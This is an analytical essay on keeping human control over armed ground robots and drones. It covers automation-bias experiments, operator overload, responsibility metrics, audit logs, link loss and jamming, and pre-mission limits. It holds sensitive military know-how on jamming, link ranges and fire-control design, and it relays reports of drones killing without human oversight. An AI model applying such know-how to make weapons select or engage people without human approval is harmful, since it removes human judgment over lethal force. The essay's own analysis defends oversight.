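In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether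 the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether it was right.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what the technology can do. People who had got every practice round wrong also followed the AI more readily than those with perfect scores.

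But switching can be reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to someone else.

Soldiers may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. Only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one, so the share of right answers lost must have been higher than these figures in both groups.

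The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians switched about as often either way. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training explains the difference, but they did not test this, and the cadets took part three years after the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the total of about 524 easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). It therefore seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start and had nothing to change.

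Operators who wrongly distrust a system can also cause deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

People deferred to the machine much more often in a simulation of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people series of eight grey images, each for 0.65 seconds and with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. After each series, one image reappeared without its symbol, and participants could take as long as they wanted to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

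When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, even though it had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but after a disagreement only 53.8 percent were. Those who changed their answers were no more confident afterwards than before, at about 48 on a scale of 100, so they seem to have deferred without being convinced.

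The two results probably differ partly because the participants in that experiment couldn't look at the symbol again, whereas the cadets had the aircraft and a guide to its features in front of them. An operator who sees only a blurred shape on his screen is more like the participants than the cadets, because he has little to check the label against.

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias when participants have nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it used specialists on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used paid online participants.

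Even experts can be misled by a machine's wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

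Other readers of medical images lost much less accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, an AI that was right only a third of the time would still improve average accuracy slightly. Average accuracy is a poor guide for an armed robot, because finding more targets does not help a person who is killed because of a wrong alert.

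In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often questioned a robot's moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is some evidence that people don't simply obey machines. But people may question a computer's moral advice more readily than its identification of a warm shape as a man, and few would describe their own behaviour as blind obedience.

Better software won't necessarily solve the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The operator may therefore get worse at catching mistakes as alerts improve, even though there are fewer to catch.

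### Tired operators and too many robots

Smith and colleagues studied 36 active-duty personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. They kept the participants awake for more than 24 hours. The participants did one session without help while rested, then three with software that highlighted possible targets, sometimes wrongly.

The participants' accuracy with the software held up as they grew tired, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. Smith and colleagues also found that trust in the software fell. Nobody did the task both tired and unaided, so the experiment can't show how much the software protected accuracy. The participants' poorer judgment of their own answers is still worrying for robot crews, because an instruction to ask for a second look when in doubt works only if a tired operator notices the doubt.

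Frequent false alarms can make operators trust a system too little, the opposite of automation bias. In a simulated drone task that Smith and colleagues cite, people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that often raised false ones. An operator who has checked 40 alerts and found only warm rocks may ignore the next one, which could be for an enemy soldier.

The number of robots per operator matters because each alert takes time to check. Suppose a proper check takes one minute and each robot raises ten alerts an hour. Six robots then take up the operator's whole hour. With 12 robots, the operator has at most 30 seconds per alert.

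Even six is too many, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If an attack sets off four robots in the same minute, the operator has 15 seconds for each, at a time when a mistake is most likely to matter. The limit should therefore be based on the busiest minutes rather than the average hour. Hepworth and colleagues also point out that assigning more robots to each person gives the machines more freedom of action while people are under extreme stress.

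### Measuring the operator's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) offer a way to measure how much an operator contributes, based on how well someone who knew only the software's classifications could predict when the weapon would fire. If that person could predict every shot, the operator has contributed nothing.

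For the kind of weapon they consider, the operator's share of causal responsibility is

share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon fires at an object, and Y is the software's classification of that object. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty measure H is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the software's classification is known. The share that remains, H(Z|Y)/H(Z), ranges from 0, when the classification determines whether the weapon fires, to 1, when it makes no difference.

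The operator's share depends largely on whether he or the software is better at telling targets from other objects. In Douer and Meyer's main example, his share falls below 20 percent when the software is more than twice as good as he is, and approaches zero when it is three times as good. They assume that a fifth of the objects are targets, that the operator and the software weigh mistakes the same way, and that the two rely on unrelated evidence. The last assumption often doesn't hold on an armed robot, because both often use the same camera.

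In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the idea on 60 students. The students sorted long rectangles from short ones, as if they were faulty and intact products, with a red or green light as advice. The theory fitted well in most conditions. But when the task was hard and the aid was accurate, students contributed 46 percent, although they would have contributed only 12 percent if they had made the best use of their information. They would have done better by always following the light.

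A large share isn't good in itself, because an operator can raise his share by overruling the software for bad reasons. His share can also be larger when he and the software both judge poorly than when both judge well. The formula ignores time, so it gives the same result for a human in the loop and a human on the loop, although the two differ a great deal in practice if the operator has fallen asleep.

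Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to outperform people at telling combatants from non-combatants, which would leave the operator with little to contribute. They see a choice between accepting full autonomy and limiting the technology, because an operator kept in the loop might be there only to satisfy a regulation and could be unfairly blamed. This is a serious objection to relying on a person in the loop alone, but it depends on the software getting better at the judgment that matters. A program that is better than the operator at finding people in the dark is not necessarily better at recognizing whether they have surrendered, and the operator may have other information about that.

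### What an independent view adds

Suppose the software examines 200 objects and raises alerts on 100. Half of the alerts are wrong, as in the earlier village example. The operator fires only at objects with an alert. The table compares four ways of handling the alerts.

| How the operator handles alerts | Real targets approved | Wrong alerts approved | Approvals that are right | Operator's share |
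|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50% | 62% |
| Looks at the same image as the software | 45 | 35 | 56% | 37% |
| Uses an independent view | 45 | 5 | 90% | 62% |

In the last row, the operator has a second view whose errors are unrelated to the software's. The operator approves 90 percent of the real targets and 10 percent of the false alerts with it.

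The third row assumes he still recognises 90 percent of the real targets but is fooled by 70 percent of the wrong alerts. The 70 percent is invented, but the same image is likely to fool both him and the software at times. He refuses 20 of the 100 alerts and probably feels he is exercising judgment, yet nearly half of his approvals are wrong.

An operator who decides by tossing a coin can score the same as one with an independent view, because Douer and Meyer's formula measures whether the operator changes the outcome, not whether he improves it. A score near zero is therefore a strong warning, but a high score is reassuring only if his refusals also tend to be right.

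The drawback of the independent view is that the operator lets five of the 50 real targets go, and some of them may attack his own side. He can reduce that number by looking longer before he decides, if he has the time.

### What each safeguard adds and costs

An overhead drone comes closest to an independent view. It sees from another angle, can look behind a hedge and can follow someone for several minutes. It is not fully independent if it also has a thermal camera, since a wall at body temperature can hide a man from both the drone and the robot. It needs a pilot, a charged battery and another radio link. It helps more if the operator sees the video instead of only hearing the word "confirmed".

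How much a second approver adds depends on how independent his judgment is. If he had another independent view with the same error rates, the two would together approve about 41 of the 100 alerts, and 99 percent of those approvals would be right, but they would reject nearly ten real targets. The gain in accuracy largely disappears if both people watch the same drone video or, as in the Apache attack, take each other's agreement as confirmation. The second approver should therefore answer before hearing the first one's answer. Adding him takes another trained person and some time, which a crew under attack may not have.

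Showing uncertainty on the screen is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Small differences in wording may matter. *Teammates Instead of Tools* found that people showed the most distrust when an agent reported what it "thinks" a target is, and suggests that they may more readily accept a report that it has "marked" one. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted people to check for themselves, while simplistic or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. A message such as "lower body hidden, no second view" would give the operator something to check, unlike a score such as "0.83".

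Separating identification from firing did little to stop participants from deferring to the robot in the simulation of drone strikes. They committed to an identification before the robot spoke and decided separately about the missile, but Holbrook and colleagues found that when the robot disagreed, the decision to fire or withdraw went against the first identification in 61.9 percent of cases. Separate steps still create a record of what the operator thought before seeing the label, though they add a few seconds per alert. They would probably work better if a disagreement led the operator to take a new look at the target instead of judging the same picture again.

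Limiting the number of robots per operator leaves the operator more time for each decision, but it also reduces the saving in soldiers that makes robots attractive. As a compromise, one person could watch many robots but enable only one or two guns at a time, while the other robots can still move and observe.

The effect of training is harder to judge. A warning alone may do little at first. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether cell samples were mostly dark or light. On the samples where the AI was wrong, participants warned about its errors made mistakes 32 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent without the warning and 4 percent without the AI. In a later phase, the error rates were 15 percent with the warning and 24 percent without it.

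Practising on deliberately wrong alerts may work better than a warning, because operators experience being fooled. The radiologists were prepared the opposite way, with ten correct suggestions in a row. The wrong alerts need to resemble the software's real mistakes, such as an alert on a calf at 600 metres. Research that Smith and colleagues cite found that errors on easy targets made people distrust an aid even when it was perfect on hard ones, so silly mistakes in training could teach operators to ignore good alerts. Crews should practise in a simulator or with the gun disabled, since a false alert on a live weapon could kill someone.

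An army that can adopt only some of these measures should probably start with the independent view and the limit on robots. Without them, the operator is unlikely to notice a mistake, even if he is well trained and his screen shows uncertainty clearly.

### Signs of nominal approval in the logs

A log entry with a name and a time shows that someone approved a shot, but hardly anything about how they made the decision. To judge the decision, an assessor also needs to know when the alert appeared, which views the operator opened, what he answered before seeing the label, and how often he refused approval.

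Very fast approvals are the most obvious sign that an operator isn't really deciding. Two seconds is too short to open a drone's video, let alone study it. But an operator who has watched a man set up a mortar for 20 minutes may reasonably approve in one second, so approval time should be measured from when the operator first sees the target.

Assessors should look at more than how quickly an operator approves a strike. Kahn and colleagues think Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searches databases for suspected combatants, reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. They think early press reports were likely wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to decide on strikes against the people it marked. If they are right, an assessor who looked only at how long operators took would miss an important decision that commanders had made earlier. The records should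 therefore include the software's threshold and the name of the person who set it.

A refusal rate means little until the assessor compares it with the rate of wrong alerts. If half of 100 alerts are wrong and the operator approves 98, at least 48 of those approvals are wrong. But if tests in similar conditions show that 99 percent of alerts are right, two refusals in 100 would be unremarkable.

Other patterns to look for include:

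- Refusals become rarer through the night, or after a commander has criticised one.
- Approval times shrink when the operator gets more robots.
- The second approver never disagrees with the first.
- The operator's first answer regularly changes to match the software's label.
- After a refusal, the same request comes back until someone approves it.

None of these proves that a particular shot was wrong. Refusals might become rarer, for example, because the software improved or because the civilians had left. The assessor can check whether the crew's approval is a real decision by giving the same crew a mix of right and wrong alerts in a simulator, at the usual pace and time of day, without telling them which are which. If they approve the wrong alerts about as often as the right ones, the software is choosing the targets.

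## What the robot does when the link to its operator fails

An operator controls a remote robot only while the connection works. Link loss, a break in that connection, can happen at any point in an engagement, including just after the operator has approved a shot. The robot's response depends on choices that designers and commanders made earlier, so an assessor has to examine those choices as well as the operator.

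### Why ground links break

Even attacks without infantry have relied heavily on the robots' links to their operators. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and small aerial drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. CSIS notes that people steered the machines remotely throughout.

Contact with a ground robot is harder to keep than contact with an aircraft, because the radio waves that carry video travel in nearly straight lines. A textbook formula gives the greatest distance over flat ground at which two antennas can reach each other before the curve of the earth gets in the way:

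distance in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. With the robot's antenna at one metre and the operator's at four, the limit is about 12 kilometres. A drone hovering at 100 metres to relay signals between the two could reach the robot from about 45 kilometres away. Hills, woods and buildings shorten these distances, and a robot can lose contact just by driving into a ditch.

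Jamming drowns out a signal with noise. It acts on the receiver, so it can cut one direction of a link and leave the other working. The robot is closer to the enemy than the operator is, so jamming may block his commands but not the video he receives. He may then see clearly that a man is surrendering but have no way to stop the gun. The opposite can happen on a weak link. Video needs far more data than a command, so the picture can freeze while an order to fire still gets through.

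The table compares the main kinds of link. Its ranges and times are textbook estimates, not measurements from Ukrainian robots. The weaknesses of radio and fibre are largely those RAND describes.

| Link | Range | Time the signal takes, one way | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Up to 12 km in the example | Under 0.001 s | Terrain, weather, jamming |
| Radio through a relay drone | Up to 45 km between drone and robot in the example | Under 0.001 s, plus processing on the drone | Jamming, a flat battery, enemy fire at the drone |
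| Satellite | Almost anywhere with open sky | A few hundredths of a second through a low orbit, about 0.25 s through a geostationary one | Trees and buildings, jamming, a network outage, the provider ending the service |
| Fibre-optic cable | The length of the cable | Under 0.001 s | A blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it |

Fibre-optic cable is the only one of these links that an enemy can't jam, but the robot has to trail it across ground that is being shelled.

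### What happens in 1.3 seconds

Even a working link delays what the operator sees and does. Suppose that video takes 0.3 seconds to reach his screen, he takes 0.7 seconds to react, and his command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the gun. The command would then arrive 1.3 seconds after the camera captured the scene. Most of the delay on the link would come from compressing and displaying the video, since the signal itself travels almost instantly unless it goes through a high satellite.

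The total is 1.3 seconds. In that time, a person running at 3 metres per second covers about four metres, enough to get behind a wall or end up beside somebody else. A man can also drop his rifle and begin to raise his hands.

If the gun is already firing, the operator's stop command takes effect 1.3 seconds after the man begins to surrender. At 500 rounds a minute, a heavy machine gun would fire about 11 rounds in that time. The reaction time of 0.7 seconds is optimistic, because the operator may not understand at once what he is seeing. If he needs three seconds of video to be sure, the gun fires about 30 rounds. Software that keeps the gun on a moving target corrects for the four metres but makes this problem worse, since more of those rounds will hit the man.

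A stop command does little to control a burst that has already begun. Short bursts help if the operator pauses after each one long enough to see its result.

If one message starts the gun and another stops it, the gun will keep firing if the link fails between them, because the stop command can't reach the robot. A safer design sends a "fire" signal many times a second while the operator holds the trigger, and the gun stops as soon as the signals stop arriving. The robot should also discard any fire command that arrives late, and the screen should show how old its picture is so that the operator doesn't mistake a frozen picture of an empty field for a live one.

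A robot that needs its operator's approval to fire (a human "in the loop") won't fire when the link fails, because no approval arrives. But if the robot can fire on its own unless a supervisor intervenes (a human "on the loop"), it can keep firing after the link fails, and nobody can stop it. An army that calls such a weapon "supervised" should be able to show that it stops firing when the supervisor loses contact.

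### Five possible responses

A robot that loses its link can **cease fire and stay where it is**. This keeps every decision to fire with a person, but leaves the robot in the open while enemy drones look for it. UNIAN, relaying an Associated Press report, puts the price of Ukraine's remotely operated ground vehicles at roughly $1,000 to $64,000 and cites a platoon commander who said the cost is significant when three or four are destroyed in a week. But when a robot is working alone, the army risks only money and the ground the robot was guarding.

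Losing the link does more harm when soldiers depend on the gun. Kyiv Post describes infantry of Ukraine's 3rd Brigade assaulting Russian positions while robots fire on them with heavy machine guns or automatic grenade launchers. If the link fails mid-assault, the soldiers lose their covering fire. But a gun that kept firing without its operator might hit them as they advanced, so it would not obviously make them safer.

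A robot that loses its link can be programmed to drive back towards its base, or just to the last place where the link worked. This may save the vehicle, but it abandons the position, and the robot has to get past mines, craters and its own side's troops. A person still decides every shot as long as the gun locks when the link fails. When contact returns, the gun should stay locked until the operator has seen a fresh picture, because the people in front of the robot may have changed.

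When the link fails, the robot can keep driving to its destination without firing. This is often the best choice for a supply run, since the load still arrives. It is less useful for an armed robot, which may reach the enemy with nobody able to fire its gun and may be captured. A person chose the destination and the decision to fire remains with the operator, but the robot could still run somebody over.

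The robot can **finish an engagement already approved**. The army loses little, and a person chose the target, but that person can no longer withdraw approval. The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons allowed this. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, when communications fail, the weapon does not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The clause did not cover weapons that the department had approved as autonomous. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that edition, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy again, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. An assessor should therefore check the wording in force.

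How far the operator's earlier approval justifies continued fire depends on how long the engagement lasts and what the target is. It seems reasonable to let the gun finish a two-second burst at an empty vehicle. If the target is a carrier full of soldiers, the first hits may put some of them out of the fight, and the operator approved the attack before that happened. The tracking software can also switch targets. If it loses a man behind a hedge and picks up someone else on the other side, it has in effect selected a new target, even if the log shows a single engagement.

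A robot programmed to select new targets when its link fails can keep firing through jamming, which is the appeal of this option. A commander may have limited the area and time before departure, but no person decides whether to shoot a particular individual. The robot becomes an autonomous weapon whenever the link fails, so an enemy can trigger that change by jamming the link. The gun may also waste ammunition on warm rocks or fire at friendly soldiers.

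When the link fails, a robot facing people on foot should cease fire by default. The commander can then choose whether it stays or returns, depending on the terrain. Letting the robot finish an engagement is defensible only for a few seconds, and only against a single object that the tracker has never lost.

The manufacturer DevDroid was still developing its system for bringing robots home in March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site summarising a BBC report. This suggests that its robots mostly could not return by themselves at the time. DroneXL does not report what the gun does if contact breaks mid-burst. A buyer should ask the maker for a written answer and then check it by cutting the link.

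### The Khartiia corps' autonomous drive

On 28 October 2026, the Khartiia corps of Ukraine's National Guard announced that its Lava regiment had carried out a supply mission in the Kharkiv sector with a robot that mostly drove itself. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), the robot covered 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route autonomously, and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. Some later reports left out the operator's part. UNIAN described a "combat mission" in which the vehicle travelled nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention".

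The drive took a good deal of preparation.

1. A different robot travelled the route beforehand and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The regiment made a 3D model of the terrain from the scan.
2. The supply robot followed this model while its cameras recognised the road, its edges and obstacles.
3. Software chose the manoeuvres. The operator could adjust the route, set the speed for each stretch and take over.

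The software therefore automated the steering on a route that people had chosen and a machine had already scanned. Driving over unknown ground would be harder, and shelling can change a road between the scan and the mission. The regiment did not explain why the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres. It also did not report whether the link ever failed, so the drive shows that the robot needed less steering from its operator but not how it would behave if the link were lost. The regiment's account of the mission mentions no weapon or firing.

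This still helps crews. Driving by remote control takes hours of concentration, and one mistake can end a mission, according to the corps' statement in Interfax-Ukraine. An operator who doesn't have to steer can watch for mines and drones. If the robot is armed, the operator could also use the time to study a possible target or ask a drone crew for another view.

None of this requires the software to control the gun. Designers can keep the driving computer separate from the firing circuit, so that no driving command can fire a shot. The separation isn't perfect, because where the software stops the robot affects what the operator sees. If the robot stops behind a wall, he may miss people on the other side, but he can move the robot or refuse to fire.

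An army may also use the operator's freed attention to run more robots. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports that Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said the operator becomes a dispatcher rather than a driver, and that the ultimate goal is for one dispatcher to handle several vehicles. The regiment also plans to extend the technology to evacuation and combat tasks. One dispatcher may be enough for a supply convoy, but several armed robots could easily overload him.

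### The case that jamming will force armies to automate firing

Jamming gives an army a strong reason to automate whatever depends on the link. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. An army that used to need eight or nine drones for a target now often needs only one or two. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as racing to build drones that can get around electronic warfare and rely less on human operators.

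Some of this work already goes beyond navigation. Konyk (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* that the ministry claims a neural network on its mid-range drones helps them to identify and engage targets and to tell decoys from real equipment. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a more troubling, unconfirmed report that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once somebody had switched them to "Terminator mode".

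If armed ground robots hold fire by default when they lose their link, the enemy can stop every robot on the line from firing by jamming it, and he will do so just before he attacks. The robots will then sit idle while Russian infantry walk past. If they already carry software that can find a person and keep the gun on him, letting them fire without an operator may be little more than a change of settings. A commander who is losing a position will be under great pressure to make that change, whatever the peacetime policy was.

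In a fight between robots, one that waits 1.3 seconds for its operator will tend to lose to one that fires at once. DevDroid's Poritskyi says that Ukrainian and Russian robots have already clashed with no people at the scene, according to DroneXL. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* relays a Wall Street Journal account of an assault in which Russian drones flew at Ukrainian ground robots, and one of the robots fired back at the Russian line with its machine gun. Russian drones also defeated the assault by 28 armed robots in November 2026, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

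American policy already leaves some room for weapons to act autonomously. The 2023 directive exempts from senior review certain weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people, Breaking Defense reported. The military's revised targeting doctrine goes further, warning that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, which reported the revision, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

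### Why better links and a hold-fire default may be enough

The figures from CSIS are good evidence for automating navigation, but they do not show that armies need to automate the choice of target. An operator can pick a tank and let the drone fly the last stretch towards it by itself, which solves most of the jamming problem. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, considers the ability to work under heavy electronic warfare the key one in the contest with Russia. He also says the goal is effectiveness on the battlefield, not 100 percent autonomy, according to UNIAN.

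Unlike aircraft, ground robots can also stop. A small drone that loses its link has minutes before its battery runs out, so its designers have to decide what it does next. A ground robot can sit in a hedge with its gun locked until the jamming ends or someone brings up a relay.

Armies can also make link loss rarer. Ukrainian teams fit standard drones with digital channels such as Starlink to resist Russian jammers, according to Euromaidan Press' *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine's advanced UGVs execute missions*. Adding a second kind of link reduces the risk further. If each link fails 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down together 1 percent of the time, or six minutes in a ten-hour night instead of an hour. The causes are often related, though, since one shell can cut the cable and knock off the antenna.

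Autonomous firing is also harder to trust when the link is down. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the US directive lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys and degraded communications among the possible causes of weapon failure. An enemy who jams the control link may also be interfering with satellite navigation, so the robot may miscalculate its position. It has probably lost the drone crew's reports as well. The software would then be choosing targets with less information than the operator had before the link failed.

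The case for automatic fire is strongest when robots fight robots, because a machine can't surrender or be wounded. A gun that fires by itself at small drones diving on the robot seems much easier to accept than one that fires at people, provided it reliably tells drones from people and nobody is in the line of fire. Ground robots are a worse target for such a gun. Ukraine uses them to evacuate casualties, so an enemy ground robot could be carrying a wounded person. Robots also tend to fight over places with people in them. After the fight that 404 Media describes, Ukrainian soldiers went in to secure the position and found Russian bodies.

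Having the robot hold fire by default when its link fails is hardest to justify where infantry rely on its gun and the enemy can jam the radio link for hours. Armies can reduce the risk to those soldiers by running a cable to any robot that covers them and by giving them another source of fire. If neither is possible, the commander should plan the assault assuming that the robot will stop firing.

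## Limits set before the mission

A robot that has lost its link can act only on instructions it already carries. Some researchers and manufacturers would rely on such instructions even when the link works. A commander would decide beforehand where, when and at what the robot may fire, and it would then fire without an operator's approval. The limits would have to provide the human control that this approval otherwise provides.

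DevDroid's planned robot, for example, would guard a set place for a set time and engage "if enemy soldiers advance", DroneXL reports. A machine can check the place and time quite easily. The last condition is harder to check, because an enemy soldier walking over to surrender is also advancing.

### What software can enforce

An order to an armed robot can fix six things.

| Limit | How the robot enforces it | How it can fail |
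|---|---|---|
| Area | The gun locks when the robot or its aiming point is outside a stored boundary | Jammed or false satellite signals give the wrong position, or rounds fly past the boundary |
| Duration | An onboard clock locks the gun | Someone extends the time without checking the area |
| Target type | The gun fires only if the software gives a permitted label with a high enough score | The software mislabels the target |
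| Number of shots | A counter cuts the firing circuit, or the crew loads fewer rounds | One burst hits several people |
| Conditions for stopping | The gun locks if the link fails, the camera goes blind, or the software detects a civilian or raised hands | The software doesn't recognise the civilian or the surrender |
| Person to be told | The gun stays locked until that person acknowledges a message | The robot only has to send the message, not wait for a reply |

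Limits on time and ammunition are dependable because a clock and a round counter can enforce them without recognising anything. They cap how much harm a robot can do but don't control whom it harms, so a robot limited to one hour and 50 rounds can still fire all 50 at civilians.

A limit on the area where the robot may fire needs a safety margin, because a 12.7 mm bullet can fly more than six kilometres. Rising ground behind the zone helps because it can catch stray bullets. A metal stop that keeps the turret from turning too far also helps, and it still works when satellite navigation fails, as long as the vehicle stays where the crew parked it.

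The limit on target type and some of the stopping conditions both depend on recognition, so they tend to fail together. If the software mistakes a villager for a soldier, it registers a permitted target and no civilian, and neither safeguard prevents the robot from firing. The wording of the order can reduce this danger. An order to fire only at tracked vehicles stops the robot from firing at an object the software can't classify, while an order to fire at everyone except recognised civilians allows it.

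### How long a permission should last

Suppose that civilians enter an area on average once every ten hours, at random times. The chance of at least one entry in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

| Length of permission | Chance of at least one entry |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% |
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 3 hours | 26% |
| 6 hours | 45% |
| 12 hours | 70% |
| 48 hours | 99% |

A commander who expects an attack at dawn can cut the chance of a mistaken shooting from 70 to 10 percent by arming the gun for that hour instead of the whole night. Renewing the permission every hour through a twelve-hour night brings the chance back to 70 percent, because the gun stays armed throughout and needs only seconds to fire on someone it detects. Renewal helps only if the person renewing the permission takes a fresh look each time and sometimes refuses.

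Arming the gun only when a drone reports movement can shorten the total time it is armed, but those minutes are more dangerous than an average minute because the movement may be a civilian.

An entry doesn't always lead to a shooting. If the software wrongly flagged one civilian in ten, like the imaginary program in the village example, it would flag a civilian about once every 100 hours. The chance of at least one wrong flag would be about 1 percent in one hour and 11 percent in twelve.

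All these figures depend on the average rate of entry, which may be based on very little observation. Suppose a drone crew watched the area for 20 hours in a quiet week and saw two entries. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from one entry every 83 hours to one every three, so the chance of an entry in twelve hours could be anywhere from 14 to 99 percent. Even seeing nobody would be inconclusive, because if civilians came once every seven hours on average, a 20-hour watch would miss them all about 6 percent of the time.

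Civilians also change their habits. When shelling stops, villagers may come back to feed their animals, and if they then enter once every two hours on average, the chance of an entry in one hour rises to 39 percent. The chance also depends on the time of day. If entries average one every ten hours, or 2.4 a day, but all happen within the same four hours of the morning, the chance is about 45 percent in any one of those hours and close to zero at midnight.

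Real missions can last much longer than these permissions. At one entry every ten hours, a robot on duty twelve hours a day throughout the intersection's 45-day defence would have met about 54 entries, so a single permission could not sensibly cover such a mission.

### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes a formal document for such orders, the "advance control directive". It would govern a machine while nobody can intervene, and the commander who signs it would accept responsibility beforehand. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the machine's users. Finally, it would cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged machine, and the records the machine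 must keep for later review. Hepworth and colleagues' meaningful human command, in which the commander sets a purpose, limits and an acceptable risk, would need a similar record.

Most of the work is done before the directive is signed. The commander goes through possible situations in a simulator with lawyers, engineers and operations staff. They slow down events that would be too fast to follow and speed up those too slow to hold an observer's attention. During the mission, the robot compares what it senses with the situations in the directive and acts within the set parameters. It sends back its log when contact returns.

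The commander who signs needs to know the system well, and Devitt suggests that senior officers should understand the directive's main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility. She compares signing to medical consent, which misleading information can invalidate, and argues that a commander who received only part of the facts can't be morally responsible for the outcome. On that view, a manufacturer who didn't disclose poor results at night would undermine the whole directive.

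Devitt leaves the limits to each country and doesn't endorse any particular weapon. She argues that if a state thinks an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, it should have a directive that explains why. Her less controversial examples are robots that search for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic cyber defences, none of which has to distinguish fighters from civilians.

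Devitt also reports extensive evidence that the medical model, patients' advance directives, fails to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few people can foresee them in enough detail. She answers that machines are easier to limit than people, and that a machine won't change its mind about what it was authorised to do. In an armed robot, that second property is also a risk. A doctor who sees that a directive doesn't fit the case can stop and talk to the family, but the robot will apply an hour-old order to whatever it encounters, even if the situation has changed.

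Patients also decide about their own bodies, whereas the commander decides about the body of someone who has not consented. Devitt responds to a related worry, that commanders risk nothing by signing, by noting that they are legally responsible and may suffer lasting distress if the machine does something terrible. These risks are real, but they do not replace the other person's consent.

### Sentry guns on two borders

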